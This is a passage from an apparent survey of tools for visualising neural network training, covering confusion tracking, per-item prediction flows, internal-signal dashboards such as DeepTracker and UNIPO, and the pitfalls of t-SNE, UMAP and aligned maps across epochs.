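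Hinterreiter and colleagues tried two remedies on CIFAR-100. They showed only the classes with the worst scores or the largest confusions, which were furry animals, children, trees and flowers, and they merged the classes into their 20 groups. The network could hardly tell one kind of tree from another, but the merged matrix hid those errors, so trees seemed to be the only group without overfitting. Going back to the single classes also showed that the network confused streetcars with buses more than with the vehicles in their own group, so the official grouping may be a poor guide to what looks alike.

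*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix with a graph for datasets with 100 and 200 classes, drawing each class as a node and each frequent confusion as an arrow. An algorithm then finds groups of classes with more confusion among them than chance would produce. On CIFAR-100, a network with 3% accuracy after the first epoch assigned images of many kinds to a few classes, including computer keyboard, sea and possum. By epoch 26, at 55% accuracy, people, trees and animals had formed recognisable groups, and at epoch 71 there were more groups with fewer arrows between them.

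The drawings are snapshots, so they have the same weakness as the slider. They also become almost empty when a network makes hardly any errors, as happened with a transformer on its training images. The method gets its counts from small classifiers trained on the network's activations, so it isn't purely a record of the network's outputs.

### Following single items with InstanceFlow

ConfusionFlow stores only counts, so it can't show which cars the network mistook for trucks in the CIFAR-10.1 result. *InstanceFlow* (Pühringer, Hinterreiter and Streit, 2020) is a companion tool that works at the level of individual instances.

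Its main view is a Sankey diagram, a flow chart in which the width of each band represents the number of images. Epochs run from left to right, and each predicted class has its own horizontal lane. A band from the dog lane to the cat lane shows how many images changed from "dog" to "cat" between one epoch and the next. The user can break the bands up into small rectangles, one for each image, coloured by true class. Selecting an image draws its path through all the epochs, whereas each band covers only one transition. If 10 images move from dog to cat and 10 move back an epoch later, the bands alone do not show whether they were the same images.

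A linked table ranks the items by three measures of difficulty. For k epochs and n classes, they are:

- misclassification score = number of epochs with a wrong prediction ÷ k
- variability = number of different classes predicted ÷ n
- frequency = number of changes from one epoch to the next ÷ (k − 1)

Here are three invented cats, followed for five epochs by a model with the classes cat, dog and truck:

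| Predictions | Misclassification score | Variability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, dog, cat, cat, cat | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| cat, cat, cat, dog, dog | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| cat, dog, cat, dog, cat | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Frequency distinguishes the third cat, on which the model keeps changing its answer. None of the measures separates the first cat, which the model learned, from the second, which it learned and then forgot. To tell these two apart, the user has to look at the path or at the coloured strip of predictions in the table. The user can also filter the table for a particular sequence of predictions.

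Pühringer and colleagues demonstrate the tool with a usage scenario on CIFAR-10, again about cars and trucks. The user keeps only images that the network labelled as one of these two classes at least once, then sorts them by high misclassification score and low variability. The top images are mostly old, bulky cars labelled as trucks. The network labelled these correctly in early epochs, then switched to "truck" one after another. It mislabelled many modern cars early on but later labelled them correctly and consistently. Pühringer and colleagues propose that the network came to rely on features of modern cars. They suggest adding more of the difficult images, but do not report retraining the network to see whether that helps.

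InstanceFlow becomes cluttered with more than about 100 selected items or about 15 classes, and it has no equivalent of ConfusionFlow's comparison between runs. The four kinds of display therefore suit different jobs:

| Display | Visible at once | Easy to miss | Comparing runs | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line chart of accuracy | All epochs | Classes trading places | Easy | Any |
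| Matrix with a slider | All pairs of classes at one epoch | Brief changes at other epochs | Limited | 1,000 in Blocks |
| ConfusionFlow | All pairs at all epochs | Which items are wrong | Built in | About 15 to 20 |
| InstanceFlow | Flows between epochs and paths of selected items | Patterns among items the user did not select | Not supported | About 15 |

### Comparing whole runs automatically

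A person can compare a handful of runs by eye, but not thousands. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compute the distance between runs from their predicted probabilities on the same images. For one image, let p_c and q_c be the probabilities that two checkpoints give to class c. The distance is

d = −log Σ_c √(p_c q_c)

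and the distance between the checkpoints is the average over all images. If both give 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If the second gives 0.1 to cat and 0.9 to dog, the sum is 0.6 and the distance is 0.51. The measure therefore registers changes in confidence that leave every label as it was.

Mao and colleagues match checkpoints from two training runs by progress rather than by epoch, because one run may simply learn faster than the other. They define progress as the position along the shortest path from equal probabilities for all classes to the correct answers, and they average the distance between the runs over all levels of progress. On CIFAR-10 they compared more than 150,000 checkpoints from 2,296 training configurations. Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths, while the optimisation method and similar settings made little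 difference. A larger network followed much the same path as a smaller one of similar design, but faster.

Vineyard distance, a newer measure, captures a different property, the change in the shape of a model's output function. Arulandu, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Grapevine*, tested it on a toy problem in which a circle separates two classes of points in a plane. At each training step, they draw the model's output as an image, where the value of each pixel is the predicted probability of the second class. The calculation then works as follows:

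1. Raise a threshold from 0 to 1 and fill in every pixel whose value is below it.
2. Note the threshold at which each hole in the filled area appears and the threshold at which it closes. Each hole becomes a point with these two numbers as coordinates.
3. Follow the points from one training step to the next. Each traces a curve, called a vine, and the vines together form a vineyard.
4. Add up the lengths of the vines, giving more weight to holes that stay open over a wide range of thresholds.

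The result is one number per run that measures how much the shape changed during training. Runs that never learned the circle scored near 0. Successful runs mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4. At the low end of that range, the model established the shape early and then sharpened it, whereas at the high end it sharpened the boundary before closing the circle. Scores above about 0.5 came from runs in which the shape kept changing, sometimes at the very end, when accuracy on the training data had already reached 100% and an accuracy chart would not have shown the change.

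Arulandu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setup and varied the batch size, the number of layers and the learning rate. None of these had a large effect on the typical score of a successful run. Most of the variation came from the random starting weights and the random choice of training points. The measure is still far from practical. It takes a lot of computation, and the experiment needed the model's output across the whole input space, which is easy to draw in two dimensions, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Two runs with similar scores may also have changed in different ways.

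### Language model answers across checkpoints

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes, so there is no obvious confusion matrix. Researchers can still record whether each answer is right or wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting change in accuracy as 100 × (G − L)/N percentage points, where G is the number of answers that become correct, L is the number that stop being correct and N is the number of questions.

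*Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rise in overall accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. Fine-tuning raised one model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 42.5% to 56.6%. The model now failed 9.2% of the problems that it had solved before, as a share of the whole set, so it must have newly solved 23.3%. Li, Xu and colleagues also trained their own models, saved eight checkpoints from each run and plotted whether each answer was correct at each checkpoint. Many answers switched back and forth between right and wrong. These plots are probably the closest counterpart to InstanceFlow for language models.

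Across six runs and three benchmarks, between 6.4% and 56.1% of all questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. The highest figures come from GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, and luck could explain much of them. Someone who guessed independently at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions, while the models were right at least once on 65% to 81%.

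Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, offer a correction for guessing. They assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. The expected share of questions that go from right to wrong by luck alone is then

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

One model that Li and colleagues tested scored 35.4% on GPQA-Diamond before fine-tuning and 36.9% after, but it got 15.7% of the questions right before and wrong after. By the formula, guessing accounts for 13.6 of those 15.7 points. The model lost 6.4% of the olympiad problems in the same way. This smaller loss is better evidence of a real change, because lucky guesses are much rarer on those problems.

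Harmon and colleagues applied their correction to nearly 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. Losses were mostly low to moderate and tended to be highest for questions about culture and general knowledge. The largest gains were in mathematics and logic. They published interactive plots of the results, but each comparison covers only two points in time, before and after a stage of training.

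Other recent tools help users read and compare the text itself. *NeMo-Inspector* (2025) shows answers from different models or settings side by side and lets users filter them with their own code. *Beyond One Output* (2026) summarises many answers to the same prompt to show what they share and how they differ. Users can also compare sets of answers between prompts, models or settings. A user could presumably load successive checkpoints as if they were different models. But neither description presents a training timeline as a main feature, and there seems to be no established equivalent of ConfusionFlow for language models.

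### What outputs leave open about causes

Different causes can produce the same record of predictions. If a model starts to classify more maples as oaks, the training labels may be wrong, the training images may be unrepresentative, or the latest updates may have damaged a useful feature. Activations and gradients can help narrow down the possibilities, but sometimes a simple experiment on the inputs or the training data is enough.

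To find out why a network favoured certain classes after its first epoch, Fröhlich and colleagues kept the starting weights the same and changed the order of the training images. The favoured classes changed, so the order had some effect. Their network also confused maples with oaks. Most of the maples had red or yellow autumn leaves and most of the oaks were green, which suggested that leaf colour might be a cause, so they recoloured five images of each. The network then correctly labelled one maple that it had previously labelled as an oak, and the probability of "oak" fell consistently for the recoloured oaks. The test used only ten images, but it gives direct evidence that leaf colour affected the predictions, which counts of confusions could not provide. They also asked 31 people to label images from the classes boy, girl and baby. People made similar confusions, though fewer of them,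 so the images and labels caused part of the problem.

A language model's answer can be marked wrong because of its format. Harmon and colleagues found that some models replied with a number when the question asked for a letter, or embedded the answer in computer code, and the scoring program marked them wrong. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning appeared to reduce common-sense knowledge, but the researchers found a gain of 1.7 percentage points when they asked the same questions in a stricter answer format.

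A model may also contain a fact it no longer produces. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asking it about the earlier ones. For the facts on which the model got every question wrong, 225 of the 327 wrong answers contained material from a later fact. This suggests that newer facts interfered with older ones, rather than that training damaged the model's general ability to answer. A chart showing only right and wrong answers would not distinguish these two explanations.

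## Internal signals recorded during training

A record of predictions can show that a classifier began to confuse maples with oaks at epoch 12, but a tool must also record internal signals to show what changed inside the network at that point. Weights describe the network at one moment, gradients show how the current batch of examples would change those weights, and activations show how the network responds to particular images or words.

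If the weights of a filter in a convolutional network have stayed the same for ten epochs, the filter may have finished learning, or it may be dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input. A dead filter usually stays dead, because the rectifier passes no gradient back through a zero. The weights look the same in both cases and accuracy may be normal, but the activations differ.

For *DeepTracker*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2018) worked with three experts who already watched several internal signals while training image classifiers. One was the ratio of the size of each update to the size of the weights, which they expected to be around 0.001. A much lower ratio suggested that the learning rate was too low, and a much higher one that it was too high. They also treated exploding or vanishing gradients as a bad sign. These statistics describe whole layers, but the experts wanted to know which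 filters and image classes were responsible for them.

### How much a tool can save

ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 100 megabytes, and their gradients take up another 100. The network also produces roughly 10 million activations per photograph. That is 40 megabytes for one image, or 2 terabytes for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Liu, Cui and colleagues put a full training run at nearly 1.2 million updates and saved once every 1,600 updates, or about 750 times.

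| Signal | One save | Saving every update | Saving every 1,600 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 100 MB | 120 TB | 75 GB |
| Gradients | 100 MB | 120 TB | 75 GB |
| Activations for 50,000 images | 2 TB | 2.4 million TB | 1,500 TB |

Liu, Cui and colleagues report higher totals for weights and gradients, with about 1 TB for the sampled log and several thousand TB for a log of every update. Their log also included the classification results, and the storage format may explain the rest of the difference. They did not record activations because they considered it technically impracticable.

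Weights are the most useful signal to save, because an engineer can recompute the activations from them. Gradients are harder to recover, since they also depend on the batch.

Saving signals less often means choosing which moments to keep. *Towards Better Analysis of Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) lists selecting representative moments as a challenge for the field, along with detecting anomalies automatically. A tool can also sample the inputs, reduce each layer to a summary, or display the signals live without saving them.

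### Metric curves in TensorBoard and live changes in ReVACNN

TensorBoard relies mainly on summary statistics. Choo and Liu describe how the user picks statistics, such as the loss or one node's activations or gradients, and TensorBoard draws them as line graphs and histograms. A histogram counts how many values fall into each range. If most of a layer's gradients are near zero while the loss is still high, the layer has almost stopped learning.

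TensorBoard updates its charts during training as new results arrive, and it can plot several models on the same chart. Hohman and colleagues report that developers use such charts to check whether a model has begun to learn, is close to its best performance or is overfitting.

An average can hide a faulty unit. If 999 units have an activation of 1 and one unit has an activation of 100, the mean is only 1.1. A histogram would show the outlier, but not which unit produced it. Choo and Liu add that these low-level displays make it hard to understand a model's behaviour in meaningful terms.

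*ReVACNN* (Chung, Suh and colleagues, 2016) draws each filter as a node that jitters while the network trains. The larger the filter's average gradient, the more its node moves, so a still node means the filter has almost stopped changing. Lines between layers show how strongly the current image activates each filter, and the tool hides the weaker half of these lines to reduce clutter. It runs in a web browser without a graphics card, which limits it to small networks.

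A second display places filters with similar weights close together. In one CIFAR-10 network, the filters formed clusters after 30 epochs, when accuracy was 32%, but had spread out by epoch 120, when accuracy was 78%. Chung and colleagues interpret the clusters as redundant filters and conclude that variety is desirable. However, the network had also trained four times as long by epoch 120, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether variety improved its accuracy.

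ReVACNN also lets the user add or remove filters during training, an early example of steering. Chung and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 20 filters and added one filter to the last layer after 15 epochs, when the loss had levelled off. The loss had fallen well below 1.19 before the change and stayed relatively low afterwards. They also trained a network that had the extra filter from the start, and its loss never fell below 1.48. They take this as evidence for changing networks during training, but they compared only one run of each. A single extra filter would not normally make a network so much harder to train, so different random starting weights are a likelier explanation.

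### Stable layers in DeepEyes

An engineer who wants to examine a network during training needs to know which layers have settled enough to be worth examining. Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018), in *DeepEyes*, estimate this from activations. For each training batch, the tool samples small patches of the images and records how strongly every filter in a layer responds to them. It divides the responses to a patch by their total, so that they add up to 1, and computes their perplexity:

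perplexity = e^(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each filter's share of the response. If only one filter responds, the perplexity is 1. If all four filters in a layer respond equally, it is 4. With shares of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, it is about 1.75, a little below the value of 2 that two equally active filters would give.

DeepEyes collects these values in a histogram for each layer, and a second histogram shows how they have changed. A shift to the left means the layer is becoming more selective. In a network for handwritten digits, the first layer shifted left after 10 updates while the second shifted right. Pezzotti and colleagues attribute the second layer's shift to changes in the first. By 300 updates, the first layer was stable and the second was changing only slightly.

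Filters can change even when the histogram is stable. Two filters could exchange roles without changing the perplexity, because perplexity doesn't depend on which filter responds. The user therefore needs the more detailed views, such as a heatmap of each filter's highest activation so far or of how often it is active. A filter that was active early on may have died, so the tool shrinks the cell of any filter that hasn't come close to its highest activation for a long time.

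In the digit network, 10 of the 20 filters in the first layer were barely active after 100 updates. Pezzotti and colleagues cut that layer to 10 filters, cut a later layer from 500 units to 100 and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In a second network, which detects dividing cells in images of tumour tissue, the display suggested that one layer was unnecessary. They removed it and retrained the network, and accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The network's original developers had reached the same conclusion after several trial-and-error modifications.

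These retraining experiments are good evidence that the networks were larger than necessary. They do not show what any individual filter did, because the smaller networks learned new filters.

### Failed training runs in DGMTracker

Some training runs fail because the loss becomes infinite or is no longer a valid number. *Analyzing the Training Processes of Deep Generative Models* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2017) presents DGMTracker, a tool for tracing such failures in networks that generate new data, such as images. In one type, the generative adversarial network, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training either network changes the other's task, which makes the process unstable.

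An expert who took part in the design described the hardest errors as those that begin in one or a few units and spread through the whole network. DGMTracker therefore records how weights, gradients and activations change over time, and the user works down from the whole run to single units:

1. The user selects a suspicious moment on the loss curve.
2. A diagram of the network shows a small line chart for each layer, covering the ten saved moments before and after. If the activations jump exactly at the selected moment, the fault is probably in that layer. If they become unstable only afterwards, it probably spread from another layer.
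3. The user opens a layer to see the curves of its units. Since there may be far too many to draw, the tool selects a sample spread evenly over the chart, using a method that keeps unusual curves.
4. The user selects an abnormal unit, and the tool estimates how much other units contributed to its output.

The last step estimates how much units in earlier and later layers affect a given unit. For earlier layers, DGMTracker uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the method mentioned above for scoring pixels. In a simple version, if a unit receives 6 from unit A, 3 from B and 1 from C, A gets 60% of the credit. Units in later layers affect the unit through the error signals that pass back from them during training and change its weights. DGMTracker estimates their share from these signals.

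An engineer can use the credit scores to decide where to look first. But a unit with a high score may only have passed on a fault from elsewhere, so the engineer still has to change the suspected part and train again to see whether the failure disappears.

### Epochs, layers and classes in DeepTracker

DeepTracker combines internal signals with predictions for each class. Liu, Cui and colleagues used it on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, a much larger task than ReVACNN's. The tool has three main views, which the user can join along their shared axes like three faces of a cube:

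| View | What it relates | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Validation view | Classes and time | A coloured strip of error rates for each class |
| Layer view | Layers and time | Charts of weight statistics, which open into one row per filter |
| Correlation view | Layers and classes | A grid marking filters that changed when a class's predictions changed |

To find important moments in training, DeepTracker looks for images whose result flips between right and wrong before or after staying the same for several saved checkpoints. It counts these flips in each class. For moments with many flips, it lists the filters whose weights changed most and adds them to the grid.

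The validation view showed that the network learned some classes almost immediately and never learned others, so most of the training went into classes of medium difficulty. In the mushroom class, the results for nearly all the images flipped between two saves and were more stable afterwards, though the experts had expected the error rate of each class to fall steadily. The learning rate had dropped to a tenth of its previous value at about that time, which may explain the jump, but similar jumps in other classes often happened at other times. A few images of white or orange mushrooms stayed misclassified throughout, whereas the correctly classified mushrooms were red.

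The layer view showed that two of the 64 filters in the first layer never changed during the run, a fault the experts had not suspected. They concluded that the filters were probably dead, suspected that the initial learning rate had been too high, and recommended a lower one.

### Switching filters off to test for cause

The correlation view finds filters that changed at the same time as a class's predictions. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of saves and thousands of filters, some of these matches will be coincidences. A change in the learning rate can also affect the filters and the predictions at once.

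One of the most promising matches concerned the "gong" class. The network usually did badly on gongs but had a better period in the middle of training. Two filters changed sharply at two moments in that period, and DeepTracker did not link them to any other unusual moment. The experts guessed that these filters strongly affected the classification of gongs. Liu, Cui and colleagues tested this by switching the filters off, and they did the same for several other groups:

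| Filters switched off | Why they were of interest | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two in the first layer | Their weights never changed | None on overall performance |
| Randomly chosen others in the first layer | Comparison | A few thousand more mislabelled images |
| Two linked to gongs | They changed during the good period for gongs | None, either overall or on gongs |
| A few in a middle layer | They kept changing late in training | None on overall performance |

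The second row shows that the test can detect filters the network needs, so the result for gongs counts against the experts' guess. Filters linked to images of grass and of curved shapes gave similar results. In these tests, no internal change that coincided with a change in a class's predictions turned out to cause it.

The tests do not rule out such a cause either. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that let data bypass layers, and earlier research found that similar networks still work after losing several layers. Other filters may have compensated for the missing two. Liu, Cui and colleagues propose switching off larger groups of related filters across several layers. A more direct test would be to take the save just after the change, restore only those two filters to their earlier weights and classify the gongs again. This would test whether that particular change affected the predictions, rather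 than whether the network needs the filters.

### Displays for training language models

Engineers who train language models commonly follow metrics on dashboards such as Weights & Biases and MLflow. Cho, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) argue in *UNIPO* that these dashboards show so many metrics that it is hard to tell how each part of a training algorithm affects the result. Model size is probably one reason engineers rely on summary metrics rather than saved copies of the weights. At two bytes per weight, each copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB, so 750 copies would take 105 TB. There seems to be no established equivalent of DeepTracker for models of this size.

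UNIPO deals with reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the better ones. The tool records the reward, the loss and the divergence from the starting policy, where "policy" means the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

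KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a token's current probability and q its probability under the starting model. If two tokens each began at 0.5 and now have 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.19. A rising reward with a rapidly growing divergence can be a warning that the model is drifting far from its original behaviour to earn the reward.

UNIPO draws a training run as a circle, with the steps arranged around it and up to four metrics shown as rings. Selecting a step shows the model's answers, with tokens coloured green if the next update will make them more likely and pink if it will make them less likely. Selecting a token shows the calculation behind its colour. Recording this detail added less than 1% overhead in Cho and colleagues' runs.

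The main example uses GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two count as better than average and the last two as worse. At step 242 of a run on mathematics problems, every answer to one easy question was correct and earned a reward of 1. None was better than average, so these rewards contributed nothing to the update, although someone who saw only the rewards might expect the model to learn most from a perfect score.

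The cause is certain here because the algorithm's formula turns equal rewards into a zero. UNIPO's display does not test how an update affects later answers. Cho and colleagues illustrate the tool with two hypothetical scenarios, one for teaching and one for choosing an algorithm.

*DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) is a dashboard that compares the internals of an earlier kind of language model before and after fine-tuning. Younes built it to find out why Arabic models do worse than English ones at named entity recognition, which means finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Published F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were above 92 for an English model and 84 for an Arabic one, even though the Arabic model had more training text. The dashboard combines data about the texts, the predictions and the models' internals, including attention, the weights that determine how much each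 token draws on the others.

Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning can show which layers changed most, but not when they changed. It also can't establish that the new attention pattern produced the new labels, since fine-tuning alters other parts of the model too. Younes also considers how each language's words are split into tokens and how consistently people labelled the data, either of which could lower the Arabic score even if attention were working properly.

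### Activations summarised across epochs

In *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, La Quang, Ugail and colleagues (2026) reduce activations much further than the other tools do. After each epoch, they run a batch of validation images through the network and save the average activation of each of four layers, so a run of 25 epochs produces only 100 numbers.

La Quang and colleagues calculate two scores from these signals, using methods developed for brain signals. The integration score is high when the layers' averages have a particular degree of long-term persistence, so that a rise tends to follow a rise. The metastability score measures how much the layers move in and out of step. They combine the two scores into an index and track its volatility, or how much it varies over five epochs.

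A fall in volatility may indicate that training is about to level off. In DenseNet-121, volatility fell below 0.30 at epoch 15, seven epochs before accuracy levelled off. Three other networks also gave early signals, but ResNet-18 never reached the threshold, and a pretrained transformer reached it nine epochs after its accuracy had levelled off. The timing of the signal also depends heavily on the threshold. With 0.25 instead of 0.30, the signal for DenseNet-121 comes at epoch 24, two epochs after accuracy levelled off. The volatility index cannot yet give a live warning because its calculation uses the highest and lowest values from the complete run.

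The integration score also differed between the datasets, averaging 0.83 to 0.98 for six networks on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 to 0.30 for three on CIFAR-100. La Quang and colleagues suggest that the score reflects the difficulty of the task. But no network design was trained on both datasets, and the CIFAR-100 runs were longer and used additional random cropping. The researchers took their preferred degree of persistence from research on the brain, and when they tried a lower value, the CIFAR-100 group scored higher. They ran each configuration only once and present the results as exploratory. Repeating the experiment with the same designs on both datasets, the same number of epochs and several random starts would show whether the difference comes from the task.

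## Two-dimensional maps of learning and tests of their accuracy

A layer's average activation hides what happens to individual images. A map draws each image as a point, and images with similar representations should appear close together. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, produces 512 activations per image just before its output layer. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that makes a table with 50,000 rows and 512 columns, and a projection method replaces the 512 columns with two. This nearly always loses some information, and the methods differ in which relations between the points they keep.

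### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread the most and uses it as the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is the perpendicular direction with the most spread. Each axis is a weighted sum of activations, so PCA is a linear method.

Suppose the horizontal position on a PCA map is 0.8 × unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2, and the vertical position depends only on other units. Two photographs differ by 3 in unit 1 and by −4 in unit 2, and are otherwise the same. They are 5 apart in the original space, but their horizontal difference is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so they land on the same spot. On a PCA map drawn to scale, two points are never farther apart than they were in the original space, so a visible gap always reflects a real difference, but points that overlap may still be far apart in the original space.

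### Neighbour probabilities in t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE, introduced in 2008, tries to keep each point's neighbours rather than all the distances. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation for n points:

1. For each point i, turn its distances d to the other points into probabilities: p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) ÷ Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²).
2. Combine the two directions: P_ij = (p(i|j) + p(j|i)) / 2n.
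3. Calculate similar probabilities from the distances D on the map: Q_ij = (1 + D_ij²)⁻¹ ÷ the sum of this quantity over all pairs.
4. Move the points on the map by gradient descent to reduce the cost, Σ P_ij ln(P_ij / Q_ij).

The loss is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between two sets of neighbour probabilities. If a photograph has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. Photographs much farther away than the nearest one have probabilities close to zero.

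The t-SNE objective also treats the two kinds of error differently. A pair of neighbours that the map has pulled apart, with P = 0.10 and Q = 0.01, adds 0.23. With the two values swapped, the pair contributes −0.02. Minimising the objective therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together and does much less to get large distances right.

t-SNE sets the width σ separately for each point so that every point has the same perplexity (the measure that DeepEyes applied to filters), at a value the user chooses. Points in crowded and sparse regions then have about the same effective number of neighbours, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size.

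UMAP (2018) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together on the map and pushes others apart. The strength of a link from one point to another is exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance between them and ρ is the distance from the first point to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster on the choice between the two methods, traces their differences mainly to how UMAP arranges the points on the map, and much less to how it models the original relationships.

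### Which distances to read

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier benchmarks and user studies to match projection methods to tasks. It groups PCA with multidimensional scaling (MDS), which approximates all pairwise distances. The questions below apply the paper's seven tasks to the animal photographs.

| Question | Better method |
|---|---|
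| Which photographs are most like this one? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Which photographs form a group? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| Does this photograph belong to no group? | t-SNE or UMAP |
| How different are these two photographs? | PCA or MDS |
| How clearly has the network separated foxes from dogs? | PCA or MDS |
| Is the fox cluster closer to the dogs or to the cats? | PCA or MDS |
| Which cluster is more varied? | PCA or MDS |

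The third row is open to dispute. Jeon and colleagues rely on a user study in which t-SNE and UMAP worked best for finding outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point much farther away than all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. Both results can hold because a map may place an outlier slightly apart without showing how extreme it is.

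The fifth row also needs a qualification, because Jeon and colleagues add in the 2026 journal version that t-SNE and UMAP show well how far classes mix but exaggerate the gaps between them. PCA is less accurate when the data don't form a roughly bell-shaped cloud, and the computing time for MDS grows with the square of the number of points.

### False movement between epochs

Suppose a map at epoch 10 shows one fox at (1, 0), another at (2, 0) and a dog at (1, 1). At epoch 11, the projection method produces the mirror image, with the same animals at (−1, 0), (−2, 0) and (−1, 1). The first fox has moved two units, but it is still one unit from both the other fox and the dog. No distance has changed and the network has learned nothing, yet an animation would show every animal crossing to the other side.

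These methods do not fix a map's orientation. The t-SNE objective function depends only on distances, so it has the same value for a map and its mirror image, and reversing a PCA axis leaves the spread along it unchanged. Random choices in t-SNE and UMAP add further differences between runs. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists, warns that each run of UMAP may give a slightly different plot, with arbitrary coordinates.

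Software can undo a pure flip or rotation by finding the one that best matches the previous map. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuroMapper* that separate maps may also differ by non-linear stretching, which no rotation can correct. Small changes in the data can also alter a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the distances by about 1% or less, and got strikingly different maps depending on the changes. They chose the changes to have this effect, which a training update would not do. However, distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so the instability could matter in practice.

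A user can check a suspicious movement on the map against the original activations. If an image of a fox has crossed the map but 14 of its 15 nearest neighbours in the activations are the same as an epoch earlier, the map has probably changed more than the network has.

### Shared axes and the Grand Tour

The simplest remedy is to use the same linear axes for every epoch. A photograph whose activations stay the same then stays in the same place, and a small change in activations causes at most an equally small movement. But the change may occur in a direction that the two axes don't show.

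The Grand Tour, an older technique for high-dimensional data, slowly rotates the view until it has shown the points from every angle. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) applies it to training. In the paper's main example, each point is an image of an MNIST digit, and its ten coordinates are the outputs of the network's last layer. The network appears to learn the digit 1 almost abruptly after epoch 14, and the digit 7 after epoch 21. Because the projection is linear, a sudden jump in a fixed view must come from a change in the network's outputs.

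Ten dimensions give 45 pairs of axes to look at, while the 512 dimensions of ResNet-18 give 130,816, so a tour takes far longer to reach any particular view. If the view rotates while the epochs advance, the viewer must also separate the two kinds of motion. Pausing the rotation solves that, but then the viewer sees only one angle at a time. Some misleading movement remains even with shared axes, because all the points will drift together if training adds the same amount to every representation.

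### Aligned maps in NeuroMapper

NeuroMapper keeps the non-linear map and limits how much it can move. It uses AlignedUMAP, which computes the maps for all epochs together and adds a constraint on the distance between an image's positions in adjacent epochs. In a simplified form, the total cost is

Σ_t (UMAP cost of epoch t) + λ Σ_t Σ_i (distance that image i moves between epochs t and t + 1)²

A flip now adds a large penalty, because a point at (1, 0) moves 2 units and contributes 4λ. The maps can still flip if λ is too small. If λ is too large, the penalty also limits the movement of points whose representations changed, so the animation looks smoother than the training was.

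Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the tool with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-50. The tool draws up to 40,000 points in a web browser, and the user moves through the epochs with a slider or plays them like a video. Hovering over an image highlights it in the maps of all displayed layers. The tool did not yet compute maps while the network was training.

In Zhou and colleagues' usage scenario, a well-trained network's map shows one clear cluster per class near the output. An overfitted network's map shows several smaller clusters within each class, which they interpret as a sign that the network distinguishes too finely between images of the same class. They may be right, but UMAP itself can also split a class, especially if the user sets a low number of neighbours. Comparing training and test accuracy would detect overfitting more directly. If the smaller clusters also appear with other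 settings, the map could then help find the images involved.

*Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) uses aligned maps to compare one layer with another and one whole network with another. The method also measures how similar two layers are.

### DeepVisualInsight

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trains a small network to draw the map. Its encoder turns a representation of 512 numbers into two coordinates, and its decoder turns any two coordinates back into 512 numbers. To colour the background, the tool decodes the coordinates of each spot on the map, passes the result through the classifier's last layer and colours the spot by the predicted class. The background is white where the classifier is undecided. The user sees coloured regions whose borders shift during training.

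Few real images lie near those borders, so the tool makes some. It takes two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, say a cat and a dog, and blends them:

blend = λ × cat + (1 − λ) × dog

It then adjusts λ by repeated halving until the classifier's two highest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by at most 0.1. Yang and colleagues limit λ to 0.4 so that one image dominates and the blend still resembles a real photograph. They add one such boundary point for every ten training images.

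The encoder and decoder learn to preserve four properties:

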